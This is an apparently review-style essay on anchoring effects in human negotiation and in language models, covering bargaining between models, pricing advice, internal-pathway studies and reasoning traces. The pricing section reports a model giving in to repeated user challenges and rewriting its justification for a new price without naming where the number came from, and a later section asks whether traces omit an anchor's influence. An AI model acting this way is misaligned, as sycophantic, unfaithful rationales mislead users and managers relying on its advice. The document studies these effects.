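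*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, pools 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 people. The average advantage of making the first offer was 0.42 on Hedges' g. Four methods of correcting for publication bias lowered this to between −0.13 and 0.32, and only the highest estimate was distinguishable from zero.

There is firmer evidence that the size of the first offer matters. First offers correlated with final agreements at 0.62, which fell to 0.37 under the harshest correction but remained significant. In experiments, people assigned an ambitious first offer got a better price than those assigned a moderate one (g = 1.14), although the corrected estimates were much lower. Ambitious offers also led to more failed negotiations and left the other side less satisfied.

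Making the first offer can also backfire. A seller who doesn't know how much the buyer would pay may ask for less than that. Maaravi and Levy (2017), in *When your anchor sinks your boat*, argue that the usual advice to go first is doubtful when one side knows more than the other. *The Information-anchoring model of first-offers* treats an offer as both an anchor and a source of information that the other side may be able to exploit.

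### A random number in a bargaining game

Petrowsky and colleagues left out studies in which the anchor was a random number, so their averages can't separate anchoring from strategic inference, in which a negotiator draws conclusions about the other side from its offer. To separate the two, de Haan and Linde (2022) compared random numbers with numbers chosen by someone who had a stake in the price (*Adversarial anchoring in bargaining*).

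In one experiment, 462 people in Maastricht took part in a single round of bargaining in groups of three. A producer named a price between 0 and 1,100 points for a product. A retailer, who shared any profit with a passive partner, could only accept or reject it. The producer knew her own costs but knew only that the retailer could resell the product for between 600 and 1,100 points. Before naming a price, most producers saw a number between 0 and 1,100 and said whether they would ask for more or less than that number.

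Producers who knew that the number was random still asked for about 0.22 points more for each extra point in that number, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.38. When the retailer or the partner had chosen the number, the increase was between 0.31 and 0.43 points. None of these increases was statistically significantly different from the random group's.

De Haan and Linde see this as strong support for anchoring and find no evidence of strategic inference. But each group had only about 30 producers, so the effect of a number chosen by the retailer could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.19 lower to 0.37 higher than the effect of a random one. Substantial inference therefore remains possible. Producers also had little to infer, because the retailers' numbers were almost unrelated to their resale prices. The retailers did not gain from choosing the number either. Producers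 asked for 772 points on average after seeing it, compared with 749 when they saw no number.

The effect of the random number in Maastricht seems to conflict with the dice experiment in Amsterdam, where an extra euro on the dice raised asking prices by only about 2 cents. The random numbers in Maastricht covered every price a producer could name, whereas the dice only went up to €9.90. Producers also had to guess what a stranger would accept, while participants in Amsterdam only had to decide what a bottle of wine was worth to them. Either difference could matter, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

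De Haan and Linde also found that producers who were more anchored on three trivia questions were more anchored in the bargaining. But three answers per person are a very noisy measure. Röseler and colleagues found no sign that some people are consistently more susceptible to anchoring than others, and their much larger analysis deserves more weight.

### What buyers said about their counteroffers

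Petrowsky and colleagues pooled 90 studies, but only 11 had measured any of the psychological processes that might explain the effect of a first offer, so they ran two experiments with 2,121 people as buyers. In one, the buyers could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and a scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Buyers made higher counteroffers when the seller opened higher.

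Afterwards, the buyers rated statements about what had gone on in their minds, such as that it had felt wrong to move further away from the seller's offer, or that the offer had made them think of the plant's benefits. Buyers who faced higher openings agreed less with such statements, although they should have agreed more if they could see how the opening had affected them.

Petrowsky and colleagues suggest that these buyers felt they had adjusted a lot, and in dollars they had. A buyer who counters a $36 million offer with $20 million has moved $16 million, while one who counters $21 million with $17 million has moved only $4 million. The first buyer may feel that she resisted the seller, even though she bid $3 million more than the second. The seller's demand may also have made her too angry to dwell on the plant's good points. These ratings are not influence reports, but they are a reason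 not to infer an offer's effect from how its recipient remembers responding to it.

### Bargaining between language models

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from a dataset of online haggling. Each model had its own target price and a randomly assigned personality. In the baseline condition, neither side received advice about anchoring. In the second, the researchers prompted the seller to use the anchoring effect by opening above its target. In the third, they also told the buyer what the seller would do.

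The buyer's utility was 1 if it paid its own target price, 0 if the price was 70% of the way from its target to the seller's, and negative if the price was higher still. The 70% mark was used only for scoring, and the models never saw it. The table shows the buyer's average utility when the same model played both sides. The figures in brackets, calculated from the utilities, show where the average price fell between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's (100%).

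| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller told to anchor | Buyer also warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 (73%) | −0.41 (99%) | −0.35 (94%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 (56%) | −0.34 (94%) | −0.21 (85%) |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 (41%) | −0.21 (85%) | −0.02 (71%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 (69%) | −0.39 (97%) | −0.19 (83%) |

The seller's instruction reduced the buyer's utility by 0.37 to 0.63. GPT-4o buyers paid almost exactly what the seller had wanted. Warned buyers did somewhat better, but the warning came with advice to remember their target, make a low counteroffer, and ask the seller to justify the price. The improvement may have come from this advice and not from knowing about the anchor.

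One pair of negotiations over an apartment, in which GPT-4o played both sides, shows why the higher prices are hard to interpret. The seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. In the baseline version, each side opened at its target. The seller came down to $2,300, the buyer went up to $1,900, and they settled on the seller's next price of $2,150.

When the prompt told the seller to anchor, it opened at $2,750. The buyer again offered $1,530. The seller came down only to $2,650, and the buyer again went up to about $1,900. The seller then proposed $2,450 and said it might include some utilities or a more flexible lease, and the buyer accepted.

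The buyer paid $300 more, but its counteroffers were the same in both versions. In experiments with people, a high opening offer typically raises the counteroffer. Here the price differed because the seller made smaller concessions and the buyer accepted the third price it heard. The buyer may have taken the small concessions as a sign that the seller was firm, or it may have valued the possible extras. Its prompt also allowed it to pay more for a very good item or for perks. Takenami and colleagues included that instruction to keep negotiations from breaking down. This is only one example, but the averages can't isolate the effect of the opening offer either, because the instruction to the seller could change everything it did afterward.

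Takenami and colleagues also gave both models a 16-question satisfaction survey designed for human negotiators. GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers gave slightly higher ratings when the seller anchored, even though they paid more. In the apartment example, the buyer's rating of its own outcome fell from 5 to 4 out of 7, while its rating of the fairness of the process rose from 5 to 6. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyer treated the seller's concession from a high opening price as a success.

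People who receive ambitious offers tend to be less satisfied, so the models differ from people here. However, the survey scores should be read with caution, because when GPT-4o rated saved copies of the same negotiations, its answers were consistent from one attempt to the next, but some averages were almost a full point higher than the original ones.

### Reasoning models as buyers

Takenami and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring. They kept the seller the same and replaced the buyer with a reasoning model, either OpenAI's o1 or QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5. The table shows how much the buyer's utility fell from its own baseline.

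| Buyer | Seller | Fall without a warning | Fall with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. Without a warning, o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o, so o1 may have been better at using the warning but no better at resisting the opening price. The comparison may be slightly biased against o1, though, because GPT-4o's baseline price was 73% of the way to the seller's target, which left less room for its result to get worse.

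The reasoning models also got better prices when nobody told the seller to anchor. In another negotiation over the same apartment, both buyers had a warning and the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o paid $2,400, while o1 made smaller concessions and paid $1,950. Some of that gap presumably reflects o1 being a better bargainer in general.

Buyers' personalities made no detectable difference to how much utility they lost. Takenami and colleagues assigned each buyer a level on five standard traits, such as agreeableness. Across six models, every correlation between a trait and lost utility was between −0.10 and 0.10. With 322 negotiations per condition, a strong relationship would have shown up, though the study tested only personalities described by a few adjectives in a prompt.

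### A suggested price for a T-shirt

A model advising a user on a price has no opponent, but it may defer to the user, giving weight to what the user seems to want or to the authority of whoever suggested a number. Researchers often call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested this in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, published in July 2026, using more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They also tried Gemini 3 Flash, which showed little sensitivity to the suggestions, but dropped it because its answers were unstable.

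The models played a pricing strategist for a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97. In other runs, the prompt added that someone had suggested a particular price, with sources ranging from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. In another test, the model gave its own price first. The user then asked whether it was sure and stated the suggested price and its source, repeating this up to five times if the model kept its own price.

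The table averages over all the sources. Where two suggested prices appear, the first is for Claude and the second for GPT.

| Suggested price | Claude: shift if suggested first | Claude: adopted after one challenge / up to five | GPT: shift if suggested first | GPT: adopted after one challenge / up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | 0% / 13.0% | −$5.26 | 0% / 0% |
| $30 or $26 | −$4.35 | 83.5% / 99.5% | −$8.30 | 0% / 4.0% |
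| $52 or $47 | −$5.38 | 99.6% / 100% | −$4.51 | 25.9% / 68.9% |
| $65 or $58 | +$0.49 | 99.8% / 100% | +$3.55 | 65.6% / 93.1% |
| $78 or $70 | +$6.41 | 97.5% / 100% | +$11.42 | 32.1% / 68.1% |
| $100 or $90 | +$5.40 | 63.6% / 99.3% | +$17.76 | 0.8% / 10.7% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | 12.6% / 83.4% | +$12.74 | 0% / 0% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | 0% / 0% | +$5.55 | 0% / 0% |

When the suggestion came first, both models moved towards moderate prices and mostly disregarded absurd ones. Claude's average price rose by about 45 cents for each extra dollar suggested between $52 and $78, and GPT's rose by about 69 cents per dollar between $47 and $70. These figures are comparable to an anchoring index, but the anchor was informative, since a colleague's suggestion is some evidence about a good price.

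Changing the source of a suggested price while keeping the price fixed shows how much the source matters. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's price by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey. The larger drop may reflect deference, or a sensible judgment that consultants know more about pricing. GPT's price rose by about $11 after a suggestion of $70, almost regardless of who made it. This looks more like an effect of the number alone, although even an intern's suggestion implies that somebody thought the price was right.

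One result fits neither explanation. When an intern suggested $58, which was already GPT's typical answer, GPT's average answer rose by about $6, to $63, away from the suggestion. Adding a suggestion can evidently change a model's answer without pulling it towards the suggested number.

The timing of the suggestion mattered most for Claude. It almost never recommended exactly $100 when it saw that suggestion before answering, but it switched to $100 in 63.6% of conversations after one challenge. The suggested price and its source were the same, so the number alone can't explain the difference. When the user repeatedly challenged Claude and suggested a price far from its original answer, its answers fell into two clusters, one at the suggested price and one near the original answer. This looks more like Claude either giving in or holding out than being gradually pulled toward the suggestion.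 But every challenge restated the price, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's doubt from the effect of repeating the number.

Claude also changed its justification to fit the new price. In one conversation it recommended $48 for a shirt, calling that a competitive price for a premium basic. After the user said that an intern had suggested $160, Claude adopted that figure and described the same shirt as a luxury product, citing its cotton, its guarantee and a 92.5% margin. The new justification did not mention the intern. The user knew where the number came from, but a manager who read only the recommendation would not.

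### An experiment to separate the explanations

Studies of negotiation between models need the kind of control that de Haan and Linde used with people. The buyer's prompt could state that a random-number generator, not the seller, had set the opening price. The seller's later concessions would follow a fixed schedule that didn't depend on that price. If the buyer's counteroffers still rose with the opening price, neither strategic inference nor a tougher seller could explain it. Repeating the test with an opening price that the seller chose would show how much inference adds. Having the buyer's user endorse the random price in some runs and not mention it in others would show how much the buyer defers to its user.

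Such an experiment should also record the buyer's reasoning before each reply. De Haan and Linde recorded choices, and Petrowsky and colleagues collected ratings after the bargaining. Takenami and colleagues reported the models' messages to each other and their survey answers, but not the reasoning of o1 or QwQ. Messages to an opponent are a poor record of a negotiator's reasons, because a buyer who realises that the seller's high opening offer has raised what she is willing to pay has good reason not to say so.

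## Explanations of anchoring and what each predicts about stated reasons

People can report that a number influenced them only if they can notice its influence. Whether they can depends on how anchoring works, which psychologists still dispute.

To compare the main explanations, suppose a random-number generator picks 200 for some people and 3,000 for others. Each person says whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than their number of miles, then estimates its length. The river is roughly 2,350 miles long. The people who saw 200 give lower estimates.

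### Five explanations of the same estimate

Tversky and Kahneman's original explanation was insufficient adjustment. A person who sees 200 realises that it is too low, so she tries 400, then 600, until she reaches a length that seems plausible. If she would accept anything from 1,000 to 2,500 miles, she stops near 1,000. Someone who starts from 3,000 moves down and stops near 2,500. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people stop too early in this way when they think of the starting value themselves, such as 0°C when estimating the freezing point of vodka.

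Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed selective accessibility instead. To answer the comparison question, a person considers whether the river could be as long as the anchor and looks for facts that fit. In their example, someone asked about 3,000 miles may picture the north–south extent of the United States, while someone asked about 200 miles only needs to think about Louisiana. These facts are still fresh in the person's mind when estimating the length. They don't expect this process if the person already knows the length, or can reject an absurd anchor such as 25,000 miles just from knowing how long rivers get.

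Numeric priming is a simpler explanation. A person who has just read the number 200 has it in mind, so it occurs to her as a possible answer when she needs one. The number would have the same effect if she had seen it in connection with something else.

In Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion, an anchor changes how large other numbers feel. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* gives the example of a giraffe's weight. A thousand pounds might seem a reasonable estimate, but it feels heavier to someone who has just considered a much smaller weight. Similarly, 1,500 miles sounds very long after 200 miles, so a person uses a smaller number to express the same belief about the Mississippi's length.

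The last explanation is that people treat the anchor as a hint. A person may assume that nobody would ask about 200 miles unless the river were fairly short. The random-number generator should rule out that assumption, but she may not believe the number is random, or may not think about it.

### What people could truthfully say

The predictions in this table are inferences from these theories, not findings, because psychologists did not design the theories to explain stated reasons. Each row assumes that the person saw 200 and explains her estimate as honestly as she can.

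| Account | What she might say | Does she attribute her estimate to the anchor? | Do her other reasons depend on which anchor she saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | "I started at 200 and went up until it sounded right." | Yes, if she remembers where she started | Not necessarily |
| Selective accessibility | "It runs through Louisiana, which isn't very big." | No | Yes |
| Numeric priming | "That figure just came to me." | No | No |
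| Scale distortion | "It's a very long river, and 900 miles is a long way." | No | Only her sense of which distances are long |
| Hint | "The question made me think it was fairly short." | Yes | Not necessarily |

If people adjust from the anchor or take it as a hint, a rationale that leaves it out needs some further explanation, such as haste, forgetting or embarrassment. If selective accessibility is right, the omission needs no such explanation, and the person's reasons are sincere and true. Checking them one by one would turn up nothing wrong. The anchor's influence would only show up in a comparison between groups, if people who saw 200 tended to mention Louisiana and people who saw 3,000 tended to mention the length of the country.

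Scale distortion predicts no such difference. Both groups would describe the river in the same way but give different numbers. Under priming, people would have nothing to report except that they saw a number. If they offered other reasons, they might have looked for plausible causes afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson argue people often do.

A mention of the anchor is little evidence about which account is right, because the comparison question makes everyone consider the anchor. Only a statement that the anchor influenced the estimate would favour adjustment or hint-taking, and even then the person might have inferred the influence rather than noticed it.

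In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, people described adjusting only from their own starting values. This suggests that people either don't adjust from numbers an experimenter gives them or do so without noticing. Röseler and colleagues cite two later projects, one on price negotiation and one on animal weights, in which people reported every step of their adjustment. In the animal project, though, the researchers had told people to adjust in steps in one direction. People can evidently describe a procedure they have been told to follow, but this doesn't show that they would follow or describe it without the instruction.

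### Whether time weakens the anchor

If people adjust step by step, cutting them off early should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues made this prediction exact with a formula:

adjustment after *t* seconds = step size × number of steps completed by then

The number of steps a person has completed by time *t* is *t* divided by the time per step, rounded down, up to the number at which she stops. Suppose she starts from 200 miles, moves 200 miles every two seconds, and stops after four steps. She reaches 600 miles by five seconds and 1,000 miles by eight. Her answer should therefore be closer to the anchor if an experimenter demands it after five seconds than if she has time to finish.

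Röseler and colleagues tested this in the four preregistered studies in which anchoring disappeared whenever people answered on a visual scale or chose between fixed options. Time pressure had no detectable effect on anchoring in any of them, and the pooled correlation was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). They conclude that the one-directional version of the adjustment theory is wrong.

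The two studies with ordinary written estimates matter most here, because a test of what strengthens anchoring needs some anchoring to begin with. One of them was a weak test of time pressure. It asked 180 people for estimates about 30 rivers and analysed the first six. Nearly everyone without a time limit finished, and the median time was 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river. People with a two-minute limit mostly answered 12 to 17 rivers, or 7 to 10 seconds each. They may have worked at a normal pace until the time ran out, and they didn't report feeling more rushed than the others.

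The other study was better. It gave people under time pressure 7 seconds per question. The 368 people in the analysis took 4.2 seconds on average with the limit and 9.9 seconds without it. The anchor had a large effect in both groups, with a negligible difference between them. Two details could still have hidden a small effect of time pressure. The anchor was on screen for 5 seconds before the time limit began, so people may have started adjusting early. Röseler and colleagues also excluded 52 people for not answering in time, and they may have been the slowest to adjust.

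The anchors in these two studies were informative. People answering the river questions were told, truthfully, that the length was above or below the anchor, and the other study presented the anchor as another participant's answer. People who take a number as advice may give it the same weight however long they have to answer. The results are therefore stronger evidence against adjustment from informative anchors than against adjustment from random ones, such as a number from a wheel of fortune. Adjustment theory also predicts that distracted people will stop adjusting sooner and so show stronger anchoring, but the replications with cognitive load did not find this.

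Strack and Mussweiler had raised a different objection in 1997. If people adjust only to the edge of a plausible range, they have a reason to adjust only when the anchor lies outside that range. Yet estate agents' valuations followed plausible listing prices, which gave the agents no obvious reason to adjust and no way of knowing how far to go. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) offer a partial answer in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. They found that people motivated to be accurate moved further from an anchor, including one supplied by the experimenter, if they were certain which way to go. When people are unsure of the direction, adjustment is harder to detect.

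Röseler and colleagues still think that some form of adjustment is the most promising theory. They suggest that people may move away from the anchor and then partly back, so extra time wouldn't necessarily take them further from it. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggests that people may also stop early because they avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Someone might then say that 2,000 miles seemed too big a jump from 200, which would attribute their estimate to the anchor.

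### Whether facts that fit the anchor come to mind

The best-known evidence for selective accessibility is the Brandenburg Gate experiment, in which participants answered questions about height and width. Only 32 people took part, and some answered about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, estimates after the high anchor averaged 1.75 standard deviations above those after the low one. When the questions concerned different dimensions, the gap was 0.24 standard deviations. Nearly all of this difference came from the high anchors.

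Strack and Mussweiler used this result to argue against numeric priming, since 150 is the same number whether it refers to height or width. The result would also fit hint-taking, because a hint about height isn't a hint about width. To make hint-taking less likely, they told participants that the values had been randomly selected.

They also found that people took longer to give an estimate after an implausible anchor. This fits their theory, because people can reject an implausible number using general knowledge, so they have no relevant facts in mind when they start the estimate. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) reports that anchoring did not appear when the comparison brought to mind the same information people would have used for the estimate anyway. The dice experiment with lawyers also fits the theory, since participants recognised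 incriminating words faster after their dice gave a high sentencing demand.

*Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments, none of which supported the theory. Four were based on a test from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, which Harris and colleagues treated as a signature of selective accessibility. The fifth used a different method.

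Röseler and colleagues consider the theory falsified, partly because of this work. Harris and colleagues are more cautious. They call the theoretical basis of some earlier tests shaky and advise against using those tests to assess selective accessibility. If they are right, the results of such tests can't refute the theory or give it much support.

Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, came closer than anyone else to testing whether anchors change what people would cite as reasons. People compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. If the comparison brings to mind information consistent with the anchor, a high anchor should make people name examples with high values, but the anchors did not have this effect. An example is only one kind of information, though, and people might still think of different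 facts about the target itself.

In a stronger test, people would explain their estimates of the Mississippi's length, and judges who don't know which anchor each person saw would read the explanations with all numbers removed. Selective accessibility predicts that the judges would guess the anchor correctly more often than chance. If the anchor changes only the numbers people attach to their impressions, the judges should do no better than chance.

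### Evidence on priming, scale distortion and hints

The pure numeric priming explanation has done badly in tests. It predicts that numbers people merely come across will affect their estimates, but in *Many Labs 2* the number in a phone's name made almost no difference. In an even purer test, people are shown a number too briefly to notice it. One team reported in 2006 that such numbers shifted estimates made under time pressure, but a later team failed to reproduce this in two large preregistered attempts, according to Röseler and colleagues. If the effect had replicated, it would have been the clearest case of anchoring that people couldn't report, because they never consciously saw the number.

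Frederick and Mochon found that seeing a number on one scale changed how people used that scale but did not affect related judgments on similar scales. This favours scale distortion over selective accessibility. If the number brought to mind facts that made an animal seem light, those facts should influence any judgment of the animal's size. They should also affect where people place a marker on a visual scale as much as what number they write, but anchoring disappeared on the visual scale.

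On the other hand, anchoring still occurred in Bahník's experiment with thirteen objects, even though the other twelve anchors should have weakened any one anchor's effect on how large a number seems. Scale distortion may contribute to anchoring, but it can't explain this result by itself.

Hint-taking explains why dice had almost no effect on the price people wanted for wine, and why anchors that might be informative tend to affect valuations more. It does not easily explain why people who call a number uninformative are anchored by it anyway. Also, a person's statement that she used a hint does not prove that it affected her. In one of the studies by Röseler and colleagues, 60 people judged how many times a letter appeared in a grid, sometimes after a hint such as "There are more than 15". Afterwards, 41 of them said they had followed the hints at least a little, but the hints had no detectable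 effect on their choices. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Several of these processes may operate at once, and Simmons and colleagues describe adjustment and selective accessibility as complementary. People may therefore leave an anchor out of their explanations for different reasons. One person may have forgotten that she started from 200, while another may never have used it as a starting point and has accurately described what she was thinking about.

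### Removing parts of a model's prompt

Researchers can change one part of a language model's input or internal calculation and record what happens to the answer. The simplest method changes only the input. Valencia-Clavijo divided his prompts into four fields: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), a comparison question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. He tested all 16 combinations of present and missing fields.

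For each of the 101 answers from 0% to 100%, he measured how much adding the anchor changed the logarithm of that answer's probability. He averaged this change over the eight combinations of the other three fields, which gives the Banzhaf value, and then averaged again over the answers. He compared the results for high and low anchors to get what he calls the attributional shift.

He did this for ten prompts in each of six small open models. The models' estimates mostly rose with the anchor, but the attributional shift often did not match. GPT-Neo-125M, for example, frequently gave higher estimates after the high anchor even though the measured contribution of the anchor field fell. It scored −1.95 on his combined score for anchoring sensitivity, while Gemma-2B, for which the two measures usually matched, scored 9.83.

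Averaging helps explain this disagreement because it removes the direction of the effect. Suppose the high anchor makes every percentage from 0 to 100 twice as probable as the low anchor does. The attributional shift is then large, but the estimate stays the same once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The estimate can also move while the attributional shift is zero, if the high anchor makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely by amounts that cancel out. A negative attributional shift therefore doesn't mean that the anchor had no effect on the estimate, or that a model would be wrong to say it did.

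The anchor also appears twice in each prompt, once on the spinner and once in the comparison question. Because the method removes both together, it can't show whether the random result or the comparison mattered more. Valencia-Clavijo says his measurements don't reveal the internal mechanism.

### Copying activations from one run to another

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. It updates these lists in a series of layers. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) transforms each token's activations separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activations into probabilities for the next token.

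Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They saved the activations from a normal run, then did a corrupted run that disrupted the model's answer. They then repeated the corrupted run with one saved piece put back, such as the activations for the anchor at layer 5. The more this restored the original answer, the more that piece mattered.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to ten questions on which the model had shown anchoring, six with the two-step procedure and four with an unrelated number. In the two-step questions, the activations for the anchor and for the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but only before the middle layers, and they didn't clearly matter more than the activations for the words naming the subject of the question. The model's own answer to the comparison had hardly any effect. They conclude that anchoring is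 shallow, meaning it happens early in processing and doesn't change the high-level meaning the model extracts from the text.

When the activations at the anchor's token stop mattering, attention may already have copied the information to later tokens, where it still influences the answer through the remaining layers. The same pattern might appear for any number that a model reads and uses, including a helpful one. Huang and colleagues chose only questions that had shown anchoring, so we can't tell whether the early effect is specific to anchoring or is how this model normally reads a prompt.

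### Tracing pathways through four models

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a June 2026 paper by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, maps the anchor's effect in more detail. The 100 questions came from the same public collection of human anchoring data as Owusu and Feldman's earlier work, and each had nine answer options. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on the low or the high anchor. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number.

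All four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were anchored, but to different degrees. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the high anchor raised the average answer by 20% of the range of options and the low anchor lowered it by 14%. In the base Llama model, the shifts were only about 4%.

To trace this effect inside the model, they measured the gap between the model's score for the correct option and its score for the option equal to the anchor. If the right answer is 27 days and the slot machine stopped on 49, the gap shrinks when the score for 49 rises relative to the score for 27. They then estimated how much each internal connection contributed to that change. A connection is a route by which one component, such as an attention head, passes information to another.

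The researchers then tested whether the top-ranked connections carry the effect. They ran the control prompt but replaced the activations everywhere outside those connections with activations from the anchored run. If the model still behaved as if it had seen no number, those connections accounted for the anchor's effect. They repeated this with progressively larger sets and scored each ranking method from 0 to 1 by how early the normal behaviour returned. Their best method for ranking connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while methods that ranked whole components scored 0.36 to 0.71. The anchor's effect therefore seems to depend on particular routes between components rather than on a few biased components.

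Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top 5% of connections, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many, but their sets transferred less reliably. With low anchors, the base Qwen model's own top 5% recovered 92% of the effect in that model, but the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. The important connections were mostly in the first half of the Llama models, which agrees with Huang and colleagues, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models, so anchoring does not happen early in every language model.

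The shared pathways look more like numeric priming than selective accessibility. The prompt never asked the models to compare the slot machine's number with the answer, so no comparison led them to retrieve relevant facts. Reading a number made it a stronger candidate, through much the same connections for each number. This link to the human theories is an inference, and the set-up may have encouraged the result. The anchor was always one of the nine options, so part of the pathway may simply match a number in the prompt to the same number in the list.

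The number of options matters. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's answers moved towards both anchors on 66% of questions. With two, this happened on only 2% of questions, and on average its answers moved away from both anchors. The measure also works less well for some models than others. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the change in the gap correlated only weakly (0.18) with the shift towards high anchors, so the connections that affect the gap may not be the ones that move its estimates.

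### Whether a written trace could report the effect

None of these experiments had a model explain its answer. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman told the models to reply with a single letter, Huang and colleagues asked for short answers, and Valencia-Clavijo scored a fixed list of percentages. The experiments show that a number in the prompt can affect the answer without any written reasoning, but they don't show whether written reasoning would leave the number out.

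A trace can report an effect that arises in the model's early layers, whereas a person can't observe the first stages of her own vision. The model runs through all its layers again for every token, and at each layer its attention heads can draw on the earlier text, including the anchor, so the trace can mention the slot machine at any point. For the same reason, an effect in later layers isn't necessarily easier to report.

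A trace also gives the anchor a second way to influence the answer. The number could affect which facts the model writes down, and those facts could then affect the answer, as selective accessibility proposes for people. The number could also affect the answer directly, whatever the trace contains. To separate these routes, researchers could take a trace that was written after an anchor of 3,000 but doesn't mention that number, and insert it into a prompt with an anchor of 200. If the final estimate stays high, the influence passed through the written facts. If it drops to the usual level for 200, the anchor was affecting the answer directly and the trace left that out.

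To attribute its estimate to an anchor accurately, a model needs access to the number and must also know that its estimate would have been different without it. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman learned this by comparing two runs, but a model writing a trace has only one. Its activations might contain some sign of how much the anchor is affecting the answer, but none of these studies looked for one. Without such a sign, a model that writes "the slot machine may have pulled my estimate up" could be guessing from what its training text contains about anchoring, which is the kind of guess Nisbett and Wilson attribute to people. The guess could be correct even if the model had not detected the anchor's effect on its own estimate.

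## What model rationales and reasoning traces say about the anchor

Models sometimes discuss the anchor in their reasoning traces, and in some traces they openly use it to reach an estimate. Nobody seems to have established how often a number moves a model's estimate without appearing in its stated reasons, because very few experiments record both the shift and the reasons. The most direct evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' analysis of DeepSeek-R1's traces.

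### DeepSeek-R1's traces

The SynAnchors prompts include an instruction to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, so the final answers contain no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 still writes a reasoning trace before answering. Huang and colleagues had a language model label each trace "Anchor-Constrained" or "Anchor-Independent". DeepSeek-R1 produced fewer "Anchor-Constrained" traces on questions where it showed little anchoring than on questions where it was anchored.

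Huang and colleagues describe the constrained label as a "sufficient mention" of the anchor, but the judge's instructions define it more narrowly. For two-step questions, a trace is constrained if it relies heavily on the anchor, for example by adjusting up or down from it or by repeatedly checking whether candidate answers fall on the right side of it. A trace is independent if it derives an answer from facts or a calculation and only then compares that answer with the anchor.

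For questions that follow an unrelated number, a trace counts as constrained if it discusses at length whether that number could be the answer, or uses it for lack of anything better. It counts as independent if it omits the number, mentions it only briefly, or calls it a distraction. A trace that dismisses the slot machine in one sentence therefore gets the same label as one that never mentions it. If the judge's labels are correct, the share of traces that mention the anchor is at least as high as the share labelled constrained, and could be much higher.

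Those mentions do not necessarily attribute the answer to the anchor, and even a constrained trace may not acknowledge a bias. For example, the reasoning "Norway must have more than 2,500 fjords, so perhaps 3,000" treats the anchor as a legitimate starting point.

The judge also can't detect an influence that leaves no sign in the text. Its prompt contains the trace but not the original question or the anchor, so it can't tell when an estimate is suspiciously close to a number that doesn't appear in the trace. These cases matter most for a claim about unreported influence.

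DeepSeek-R1 both drafted the questions and judged the reasoning, so any blind spot in its own reasoning could also affect its judgments. The groups were also small, as DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of the 60 two-step questions and only 6 of the 40 with an unrelated number. The comparison for irrelevant anchors therefore depends on six questions, and the measure used to select them counts shifts away from the number as well as towards it.

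Huang and colleagues suggest that other information in the trace gradually dilutes the anchor's effect. Alternatively, the model's knowledge could explain both results. A model that can recall many facts about pelicans would write those down, and its estimate would be hard to shift. Without such facts, it would write about the slot machine instead, and the anchor would shift its estimate more easily.

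Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that models anchored less when told to restate the numbers in a prompt, though the test had only five questions. So mentioning the number probably isn't what causes the anchoring.

### Experiments that collect no reasons

In most anchoring experiments with models, researchers never ask for an explanation, so the results can't add to this evidence. Examples include Valencia-Clavijo's experiments and those in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models and recorded how long they reasoned, but scored the models on the option they chose.

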